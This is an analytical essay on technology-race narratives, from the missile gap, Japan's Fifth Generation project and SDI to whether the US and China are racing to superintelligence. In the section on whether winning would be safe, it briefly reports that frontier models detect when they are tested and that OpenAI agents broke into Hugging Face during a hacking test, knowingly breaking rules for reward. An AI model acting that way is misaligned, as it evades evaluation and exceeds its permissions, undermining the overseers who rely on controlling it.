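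On 21 September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, according to the declassified *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), published by the State Department. This was still too high, but their new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963 was right. The Air Force dissented and put the current number at about 50. One of its four reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability", so Khrushchev's threats were still influencing the Air Force after most of the other agencies had seen the photographs.

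Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missile strength gave him about three years of prestige and perhaps some extra deterrence, but then it began to hurt him. Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the United States was behind in missiles. His officials soon learned that it was ahead, but his administration kept expanding the missile force, and by 1967 the country had 1,000 of its new Minuteman ICBMs. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that America had the stronger nuclear force, which weakened Khrushchev's bargaining position in the dispute over Berlin. Historians often list the exposure of Soviet inferiority among his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

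Nobody can say exactly how much the missile gap scare cost the United States, because it would have built many ICBMs anyway. The diplomatic damage is easier to trace. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 that was looking for missile sites deep inside the Soviet Union and captured its pilot. A summit meeting in Paris collapsed two weeks later. But the uncertainty about Soviet missiles also strengthened the case for reconnaissance satellites, which later let both superpowers count each other's missiles.

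The Soviet Union eventually built a large force. A later estimate in the same State Department collection projected that it would have 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964. Penkovsky had called the gap a hoax but had also warned of this buildup, so the people who exaggerated the threat were wrong mainly about its date and size. But the early panic had encouraged the United States to build quickly, which left Soviet planners with a much larger American force to match.

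### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project, a programme to develop reasoning computers that ran from 1982 to 1992, was an attempt to coordinate expectations. The British computer scientist Philip Treleaven thought the plan was the most valuable part of the project. His *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* describes how Japanese officials brought the country's experts together, gathered what was known elsewhere, and then built a consensus about the future of computing and distributed it to industry. Companies could see what their competitors and the government expected, unlike the firms in the numerical example.

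Americans heard a different account of the Japanese project. It drew on the work of Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist who had pioneered expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Feigenbaum praised the project in a 1981 speech in Tokyo, but Garvey reports that he then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In a 1983 book, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan meant to dominate the knowledge industry and could reduce the United States to "the first great postindustrial agrarian society".

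Sources disagree about how far this was from the truth. *The Next Generation Computer*, by Donahue, describes the project as an effort to overtake the American computer industry, so Americans had reason to see a competitor. Garvey describes it as basic research with no plans for a commercial product. Both can be right, because a ministry may hope to lead an industry one day without having anything to sell, but Feigenbaum and McCorduck treated that hope as an existing capability.

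Japan spent about $400 million on its project. By Garvey's figures, the US Defense Department responded with Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme of about $1 billion. Britain's Alvey programme cost $500 million, and the European Community's ESPRIT cost $1.5 billion over five years. Together, the three programmes cost more than seven times as much as the Japanese project that had alarmed their sponsors, excluding a research company that 13 American corporations set up. The ratio overstates the effect of the scare, since the European programmes covered much more than AI and Europe had been worrying about its computer industry for years. Garvey also thinks ESPRIT was partly a response to the American programme as well as to Japan's. A later paper, *“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020), compares the episode with today's rivalry between the United States and China.

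None of the AI projects delivered what their sponsors had promised. The New York Times reported in June 1992, in an article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, that Japan had missed many of its goals and was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Foreigners had feared Japan's ability to stick to a long plan, but that ability kept its researchers on a path that had looked sensible in 1982 and no longer did. Strategic Computing also "over-promised and under-delivered", in the words of War on the Rocks, and faded away in the early 1990s. The independent writer Gwern, reviewing a history of the programme, blames the technology more than the managers, because expert systems and autonomous robots were too hard or needed computing power that nobody had. In the numerical example's terms, governments had persuaded enough people to invest, but the technology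 had too small a chance of working.

The spending still had benefits. The Japanese project trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers. Strategic Computing supported research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, where in 1989 a small neural network learned to steer a van, an early success for the approach that later replaced expert systems. The largest benefit may have been in Europe. Before the Japanese project, according to Treleaven, European companies and universities had little contact even within one country, and almost none across borders. ESPRIT and Alvey made joint research normal, and his university, University College London, came to work more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. Treleaven benefited from the new funding and had reason to think well of it. But joint research between companies and universities would have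 been worthwhile even if Japan had posed no threat.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), commonly called Star Wars, was to develop lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of them in space, that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight.

The United States never built such a shield. The programme had cost $30.4 billion by September 1993, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The auditors found that administrations had repeatedly planned for more money than they were likely to get, and that Congress had given the programme 29% less than requested on average. Spending on beam weapons fell from a peak of $827 million in 1988 to $162 million in 1993, according to another GAO report. In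 1991 the first President Bush narrowed the programme's aim to stopping small attacks. The auditors expected it to have yielded 97 commercial products by the end of 1993, such as software for designing the cooling of computer chips. Those are minor returns for the money, although work on interceptors also contributed to later defences against shorter-range missiles.

Supporters argue that SDI justified its cost in another way, by confronting Soviet leaders with a contest they could not afford and so helping to end the Cold War. Its first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, has always felt that SDI played some role, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. The negotiating record gives this argument some support. Mikhail Gorbachev made SDI a central issue at his 1985 and 1986 summits with Reagan. At the second, in Reykjavik, he offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons but withdrew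 the offer when Reagan refused to limit the programme.

Evidence from Soviet archives counts against the stronger versions of this claim. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programmes in response to SDI, but most of the projects already existed. The defence industry had included nearly all the country's launchers and satellites, even the Mir space station, probably to protect their funding. The leaders made no commitment to deploy a missile defence, and an official commission had already judged that even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

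By the summer of 1987 Soviet engineers had worked out cheaper ways to counter the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). They could shorten the time a missile's engines burned, spin the missile so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, add decoys, or attack the American satellites directly. Most of these plans were not carried out, because Soviet leaders intended to use them only if the United States went ahead with SDI. Reagan's arms-control adviser, Paul Nitze, had argued in 1985 that a missile defence made sense only if adding to it cost less than overcoming it. By that test SDI was a poor way to exhaust the Soviet economy, because the countermeasures looked cheaper than the defence.

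Podvig concludes that SDI complicated arms control and did not bring the end of the Cold War closer. Elsewhere, Podvig (2013) points out that the Soviet Union started new missile projects in the mid-1980s to get past a defence like SDI. His evidence is strong on what the defence industry proposed and what officials approved, but one adviser's papers are a weaker guide to Gorbachev's private fears and do not show the total cost of the Soviet response.

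If Soviet scientists thought the shield would fail, it is odd that Soviet leaders objected to it so fiercely. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, suggests that Soviet officials worried less about the shield than about weapons in orbit that could strike the ground within moments. Reagan had described a shield, but the people he most needed to reassure saw a new means of attack. Two American analysts calculated in 1985 that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set cities on fire. Gorbachev raised the danger in a letter to Reagan in June 1985 and added that neither side could rely on assurances of good intentions. Reagan replied that the United States did not mean to use the programme to gain any advantage. In March 1986 physicists advising the State Department judged such weapons feasible but much less useful than the nuclear missiles both sides already had,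 and Reagan made the same argument at Reykjavik.

In March 1986, Gorbachev asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" In early 1987 he stopped making SDI a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, but Westwick finds that Soviet negotiators kept linking it to cuts in long-range missiles until 1989. SDI therefore influenced Soviet decisions, mostly by making agreements harder to reach for several years. There is little evidence that it forced the Soviet Union into ruinous spending.

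American officials also considered faking a success. In 1993 four unnamed former officials said that the programme had rigged a test in 1984 and that its deceptions had led Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars, in a story summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. GAO investigated, and its *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) found that the Defense Department had prepared to make near misses look like hits in the first two of four interceptor tests. The department dropped the plan before the third test, and the fourth interceptor hit its target. The plan had affected no result, so it can hardly have cost Moscow billions. The department had meant to mislead Moscow, but it also never told Congress, which was paying for the programme, about the plan or about the steps it took to make the target easier for the interceptor to detect.

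### Stuck with the story, or no longer believed

A government's claims about its technology can also limit what it can later agree to. Counting Soviet missiles would have exposed Khrushchev's boasts, so he had one more reason to refuse the inspections that Western governments kept proposing. The secrecy protected his bluff and also let the US Air Force keep assuming there were missiles in places nobody had photographed. A weapons programme is useful as a bargaining chip only if its owner is willing to give it up. At Reykjavik, Reagan was reluctant to trade away missile defence because he had promised the public a shield and believed in it himself.

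Researchers who rely on promises to win funding face the same trap. In the late 1950s the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, about thirty years later than they had predicted. Garvey argues that such statements helped persuade the newly founded ARPA to fund AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that researchers delivered much less than they had promised, felt that they could not promise less in the next proposal, and so promised more. In the early 1970s ARPA cut some contracts from two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

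People who make false or exaggerated claims about technology don't always suffer the loss of credibility that follows. Kennedy won the 1960 election after warning of a missile gap that did not exist. Feigenbaum got the national programme he had asked for, and the funding cuts of the late 1980s affected the whole field of AI, including people who had made no such claims. Garvey quotes a participant at a Strategic Computing conference who considered the programme a success before it had produced anything, because "We've got the money".

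Exaggerating a threat may also lead people to discount later warnings that are true. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist whose work had added to the alarm of the late 1950s, compared official American forecasts with the number of missiles the Soviet Union went on to build. He found that from the early 1960s the forecasts had usually been too low. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Analysts may have overcorrected after the false alarm over the missile gap, or may simply have failed to foresee how fast the Soviet Union would build.

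## Is there an AI race? The argument taken premise by premise

American forecasters credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of missiles it did not have, and a few years later predicted fewer than it went on to build. People who believe that the United States and China are racing towards a decisive AI capability may be exaggerating in the same way, but dismissing the idea could mean underestimating a rival. The argument for racing combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

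### What makes a contest a race

A race needs a finish line, a prize for crossing it first, and at least two rivals trying to get there. The effort to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War had a clear finish line and an enormous prize, but for most of that time only one serious competitor. American scientists feared a German bomb, while German officials had concluded by 1942 that they could not build one in time to affect the war. The US government learned late in 1944 how little Germany had done, but continued its own bomb project.

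An arms race is a military build-up in which two states keep adding weapons in response to each other. CNAS (2021) accepted that countries were competing to adopt AI for military use, but found that this competition did not meet the traditional definition. Spending has grown a great deal since then. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out one remaining difference from older arms races. Planes and missiles are easy to count and AI is not, so two governments can disagree about who is ahead.

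Economists call it an innovation race when companies compete to be first with an invention, as laboratories do in Bryan and Lemus's model. In *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), Schmid, Lambach, Diehl and Reuter adapt the term to states. According to their research group, PEASEC, they found that governments have opportunities to cooperate across borders but rarely use them.

*Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025), a German summary of the study, lists four differences between this "geopolitical innovation race" and an arms race. In the innovation race, both sides can gain, and networks of companies, universities and ministries do the work, rather than states acting as single units. Governments want growth and status as well as security, and they usually describe AI as a key technology with many uses, seldom as a weapon. The evidence is 34 Chinese,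 American and EU strategy papers. Those the summary cites date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT, so they offer little evidence on whether any government has since begun to pursue AGI.

An open-ended rivalry has no finish line. Carmakers have competed for more than a century, and the leader in one decade can be third in the next. The difference matters for policy because coming second in a race for a decisive weapon could be ruinous, whereas a country that comes second in an open-ended rivalry keeps its industry and can try again.

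### The case for racing

The fullest case for racing is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argues that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that China could become competitive quickly once its leaders took AGI seriously. He concludes that democracies need a lead long enough to let them slow down at the most dangerous moments.

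Four months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly, deny adversaries key hardware and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the democracies had won the Cold War.

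Official American texts contain less reasoning. In November 2024 the US-China commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Put together, these writings rest on five premises:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is near.
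2. The first state to build it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. China is trying to build it.
4. The United States can keep its lead.
5. Winning is safe for the winner.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both make a weaker claim than the last of these premises, and one that is easier to defend. They hold that an American victory would be dangerous, but less dangerous than a Chinese one.

One can also support US policy without accepting every premise of the argument. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) observed that most of Washington wanted to preserve a general technological lead over China, which does not require a sprint to superintelligence. Despite its language about winning, the AI Action Plan of 2025 is largely about infrastructure, deregulation and exports, all of which an official can support while thinking superintelligence is decades away.

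### How near is transformative AI?

When Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, Lawfare reported that he expected AGI as soon as 2027. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, might arrive within one to two years.

The best evidence for such dates is how quickly AI has taken over skilled work. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei points out that models could hardly write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. This matters more than progress in translation, for example, because AI companies can use models that program better to build better AI. Outside tests, such as the British and American hacking trials of Kimi K3 and its American competitors, also show high ability.

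Amodei runs a company that raises money on the expectation of powerful AI, so his forecast needs support from people with less at stake. The largest survey of AI researchers provides some support. Its 2,778 respondents estimated in 2023 that AI had an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Respondents to a similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. Rendall and colleagues add that estimated timelines have since shortened quickly and that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

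But small changes in wording changed the survey's answers a lot. Asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, respondents put the even-odds date at 2116. The two questions are too similar to justify a 69-year gap between the answers, so neither date deserves much confidence.

Inventions also take time to put into use. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues argue that a design for a better aircraft still has to go through testing, procurement and manufacturing. Programming may be a poor guide to such work because a computer can check in seconds whether a program runs, but nobody can check a new fighter jet or tax policy that way.

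Researchers also disagree on what would count as AGI. A comment article in *Nature* in early 2026 argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. If that is right, the world has crossed one of the proposed finish lines and neither superpower dominates the other. Advocates of racing can reply that they meant superintelligence, but then they need a separate forecast of how long that will take to reach.

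The premise that transformative AI is near has gained the most support since Aschenbrenner wrote. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecasts for which Aschenbrenner gave dates, and found those on computing and energy more convincing than those on politics. A government would be imprudent to assume that transformative AI is more than a decade away, but it could accept that the technology may arrive sooner and still reject the argument for racing.

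### Would the first to arrive win everything?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), which he defined as one sufficient for "complete world domination". His argument depends on how quickly AI improves. If an AI can improve its own design, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and the first project to start this process may pull away before the others can react. But if improvement takes decades, rivals have time to copy, buy or steal what the leader has.

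A simple calculation shows how much depends on speed. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with one of them L months behind, and the research their AI can do doubles every d months. The leader's advantage at any moment is then

2^(L/d)

A three-month lead can be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how fast capacity doubles. If it doubles every year, the leader has 1.19 times its rival's capacity. If it doubles every month, the leader has eight times as much, and if it doubles every week, more than 8,000 times. These figures assume that neither side runs short of chips, electricity or time for experiments. Such shortages would limit growth soonest if capacity doubled every week.

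Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to make a similar argument. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He then supposes that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to at least the coalition's 20 to 30 years.

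By the same arithmetic, the present three-month lead in public models would be worth about two and a half years of ordinary progress. A lead of that size has rarely decided a war between great powers. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of months could be decisive, but only in a faster intelligence explosion, the runaway self-improvement that Bostrom described.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. China does, so an American advantage would be decisive only if it removed China's ability to retaliate. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this, with better sensors to find submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and cheap interceptors to stop any missiles that were left. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it, and argues that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence. The history of SDI supports his view a little, since Soviet engineers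 found ways around the proposed shield that looked cheaper than the shield itself. But they had years to do it, and a rival facing superintelligence might have less time.

Building the first atomic bomb did not give the United States control of the world either. The country had a monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb or dominating eastern Europe. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute argues that being first mattered greatly in the Second World War, when the two sides were fighting for survival, but that it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth mattered much in the Cold War. Even overwhelming military technology does not settle every conflict, as the Taliban's return to power in 2021 showed.

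Another reply is that AI resembles electricity more than the atomic bomb. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge argues that AI is a general-purpose technology whose value lies in economic growth. Ding's work on earlier industrial revolutions implies that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains more than the one that invents it. This describes AI well so far, but it does not refute Bostrom, who was writing about a machine that, unlike any earlier general-purpose technology, could do its own research.

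Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that a monopoly on superintelligence would be decisive, and conclude that rivals would not permit one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state bids for dominance, another sabotages the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage deters both from bidding. The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate.

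For sabotage to work as a deterrent, each state has to see how far the other has got, recognise a dangerous project in time, and damage it badly without starting a larger war. Satellites can find a giant data centre, but they cannot show that the engineers inside have discovered a better algorithm. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research, although they think it might take the risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. By then it may be too late, so sabotage looks more like a source of crises than a dependable deterrent. The threat of sabotage still weakens the case for racing, because winning would be worth less if the leader had to fight to benefit from it.

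### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI." They reported that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate for reaching it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a large state project to build it. The leaders wanted AI to raise productivity and help the economy move beyond cheap exports.

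The main programme, "AI Plus", fits that description. It aims for the "extensive and in-depth integration" of AI with all industries, as quoted in the Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025), and its numerical targets are for adoption. In its October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, the Communist Party called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. The language is competitive, but it refers to the use of AI in factories and services.

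There is some evidence on the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of AGI, though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. Company founders have been much clearer. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company was aiming for AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

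Some Chinese companies say they are working towards superintelligence, while the government mainly promotes applications. The two aims are compatible, since the same data centres serve both and customers for ordinary AI help to pay for research. Money limits how fast the companies can go. Rhodium estimates that China's build-out is 15–20% of America's, which would be strange if China's leaders believed the country's survival depended on reaching superintelligence first. Beijing's delay in buying Nvidia's H200 chips would be even harder to reconcile with that belief.

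The same standards should apply to the United States, and by some of them it is not racing either. The US government never set up the AGI project that the US-China commission had recommended, and it approved sales of H200 chips to China, its supposed rival. However, several very rich American companies openly aim at superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that these companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification. This is slightly overstated, because Moonshot and DeepSeek are also trying to build AGI, though they are a few months behind and have far fewer chips.

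Ó hÉigeartaigh made the longer case in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. (Who promotes it, and what they gain, is a separate subject from whether it is true.)

Critics of the race narrative had earlier tended to argue that China was too far behind to matter. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed 62 academic works published by 2024, along with major policy papers, and traced the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* article of October 2018. Writers who accepted the narrative pointed to military uses of AI, spending by both governments and the Chinese army's interest in "intelligentized warfare". Critics objected that it exaggerated Chinese capabilities, served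 technology companies and defence contractors, made cooperation harder and left out every country except the United States and China.

Some of that criticism is now out of date. One of the reviewed works counted 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones, and an index of governments' readiness for AI ranked China 23rd. Neither figure would lead anyone to expect the three-month gap of December 2026. The reviewers' method may also have favoured sceptics, because they searched for the phrase "AI cold war", which people often use to criticise the idea. The criticism that still holds concerns China's intentions, which model counts do not measure.

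People who take Chinese ambition more seriously have three replies. Aschenbrenner argues that current policy is a poor guide to future policy. Google looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was competing hard a year and a half later, and he expects Beijing to react similarly once it grasps what is at stake. Anthropic's 2026 paper on AI leadership stresses the consequences of a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI, which it calls "among the greatest threats" to a successful transition because AI could replace the human enforcers on whom repression has always depended. Others point out that a secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan.

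The most serious of these is that China could later change course. The premise then becomes that China could race if it chose to. That justifies watching for signs of a change and protecting laboratories from theft. It is a weaker reason to race now, particularly if American racing would persuade Beijing to start. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) warns of this effect. A secret programme large enough to matter would need chips and electricity on a scale that is difficult to hide, although a small team inside an existing data centre would be easier to miss.

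Beijing's public position does not seem to have changed much during 2026. In October, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also cite a contrary sign, an NBC News report from a year earlier that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. But most of their evidence on China's aims dates from 2025, so it shows what Beijing wanted before this year's advances better than what it wanted after them. In September China agreed to a dialogue with Washington on AI's risks and benefits, though a government that was secretly racing might do the same.

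### Can a lead last?

The United States leads because it has several times more chips and money than China. Tighter rules on renting Nvidia chips abroad may widen this lead in 2027. Aschenbrenner expected better algorithms to give Western laboratories an advantage equal to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He also thought they would lose this advantage unless they greatly improved their security, because Chinese spies could steal the algorithms or the weights of finished models.

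Much of the copying requires no theft of weights. A developer can distil a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the good answers, often with the reasoning that led to them. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well this works by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own R1 model. One of these smaller models, based on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it solved 47%.

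American companies and officials say that Chinese laboratories do this to American models on a huge scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. If the accounts belonged to the companies named, these accusations show that copying is common, but not how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it. Measuring that would require training the same models without the copied answers.

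A company that relied on distillation alone could stay close behind the leader but would struggle to overtake it, because it would be learning from the leader's model. DeepSeek's researchers concluded much the same from their experiment, writing that going beyond the current frontier might still take stronger base models and more large-scale training. The leader can also stop selling access. If an American company built a model that could confer a decisive advantage, it would have strong reason to keep the model internal, where competitors couldn't query it to train their own. Distillation therefore explains more about why today's public models are close in capability than about what would happen in the final stage of a race.

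Open-weight releases also make a lead harder to keep, because nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that a prominent Chinese model, Yi-34B, used essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. Werner likewise thought Meta was giving Chinese laboratories a foundation to build on. By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese, so American developers now do much of this borrowing.

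Ideas can also spread without anyone copying a file. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors, had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that espionage might make any advantage short-lived. Important information leaked to the Soviet Union even from the Manhattan Project, which had military guards and isolated sites. A company with thousands of employees is less likely to keep a secret, because they change jobs and socialize with competitors.

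There is also no single lead to keep. The Brussels think tank Bruegel, in *What can Europe learn from China's critical-tech innovation push?* (2025), found the United States ahead overall in AI, chips and quantum computing, but China excelling in AI for video and audio and in aerial vision. An army might value a lead in aerial vision more than a lead in chatbots.

The United States can probably stay a few months ahead in general-purpose models for some time, as it has since 2023. A two-year lead, which Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive for safety, looks out of reach unless chip controls become much more effective or AI starts to speed up AI research.

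### Would winning be safe?

A laboratory that reached superintelligence first would still have to control it, and Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it could. Training rewards a model for what it does and leaves its reasons largely unknown, and frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test of their hacking skills. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of this break-in as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

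Aschenbrenner's answer is that the leader can spend some of its lead on safety. He gives the example of delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure the systems are trustworthy. That is sensible if the lead is two years. With a lead of three months, the United States would finish the pause three months behind. He says himself that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety at all, so on his own reasoning the current gap does not provide the benefit that was supposed to justify racing for it. (American laboratories' unreleased models may be further ahead than the public ones, but the same may be true in China.)

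*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions that motivate a race also make it self-defeating. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence. If China could keep pace by spying, the United States would gain nothing. If the spying failed, China would have a motive to attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid both outcomes only if China didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it was winning. In the last case, the race would be so close that neither country could be cautious without risking defeat.

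To gain a decisive advantage over every other military and every other AI, the United States would probably need its AI to improve extremely rapidly, because slower progress would give rivals time to copy it or intervene. But methods of controlling AI are most likely to fail after a rapid jump in ability, since engineers would have tested them only on much weaker systems. If control did hold, a handful of people in a company or agency would command a force stronger than the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this.

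Amodei shares part of that worry. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious danger but also lists democratic governments and AI companies, including by implication his own. He compares democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which people need but which can attack the body. He would still arm them, within limits, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies.

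Whether a government should race also depends on what it expects its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America holds back. In this example, either a Chinese victory or a loss of control in China would be as bad for the United States as losing control of its own system. A government that cared only about national survival would race, since 10% is less than 20%. If an agreement with good inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the same government would hold back.

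They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint so long as the other is restrained too. In their illustration both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the last two figures the wrong way round, but the text makes the meaning clear.) Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth

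2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

so holding back is better whenever p exceeds one in nine, or about 11%. That is a low bar, and it is low because the lone winner gets only 2. If winning alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% sure of its rival. If it were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, the standard case in which two players who each choose sensibly both end up worse off.

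Most of the disagreement about racing is over that number. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, puts it below zero. He calls the contest a suicide race because nobody knows how to control the result and both sides would lose if either finished. Aschenbrenner puts it much higher. He also expects p to be small and considers a treaty fanciful, because a government that agreed to stop could break the agreement and reach superintelligence before the other responded. His pessimism about treaties is more convincing than his confidence that a narrow lead would leave time for safety.

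### Which contests are real

The competition among AI companies fits the definition of a race best. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper describes it as "barely controlled" and counts about five companies in it, perhaps as few as two and at most a dozen. They know roughly what the next finish line is, customers and investors reward whoever gets there first, and all of them are plainly trying to do so. But it is a series of short races, and a company that loses one can win the next.

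The Hoover paper also describes a race between the superpowers. There is overwhelming evidence of open-ended rivalry between them in chips, exports, military uses and prestige, but much less evidence that both governments are heading for one decisive finish line. Chatham House (2026) expects more countries to develop their own AI and their own "chokepoints" (supplies that others cannot do without), which could produce a fragmented contest with several centres.

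Anyone who gave each of the five premises a 70% chance, and treated them as independent, would think the whole argument only 17% likely to be sound. Even a 17% chance of permanent domination by a rival would justify a great deal of effort, so the argument would still deserve attention. However, the premises are not independent, and the conclusion depends most on the claim that whoever builds transformative AI first gains a decisive advantage. If that claim is true, even a modest chance that China will start racing is alarming. Otherwise, the United States has no more reason to take extreme risks than it has in any other industry, even if transformative AI is near and China is trying hard to build it.

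The same claim undermines the hope that winning would be safe. If AI improves slowly, the leader has time to make its systems trustworthy, but rivals also have time to catch up, so a lead of a few months gives little advantage. If AI improves so fast that a three-month lead is decisive, the winner has only those three months to learn how to control it.

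## Who promotes the race narrative, and who accepts it

Politicians who call for victory in an AI race seldom examine each of its premises. They repeat a story they heard from a company, a think tank or an official, often one who wanted a particular policy. *When the Chips Are Down*, a May 2026 preprint by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Hashim and Snell, gives the most detailed account of how the story spread in the United States. Liu's article for Transformer draws heavily on the preprint. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, had covered some of the same material in *US-China AI Race* (2023).

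### How the story reached Washington

In November 2017, four months after China published its AI plan, Eric Schmidt told a security conference that the Chinese would catch up by 2020 and "be better than us" by 2025 (quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*). Chinese models were still months behind in 2025. Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on AI. When it closed in October 2021, he and its executive director founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded think tank with the same goals.

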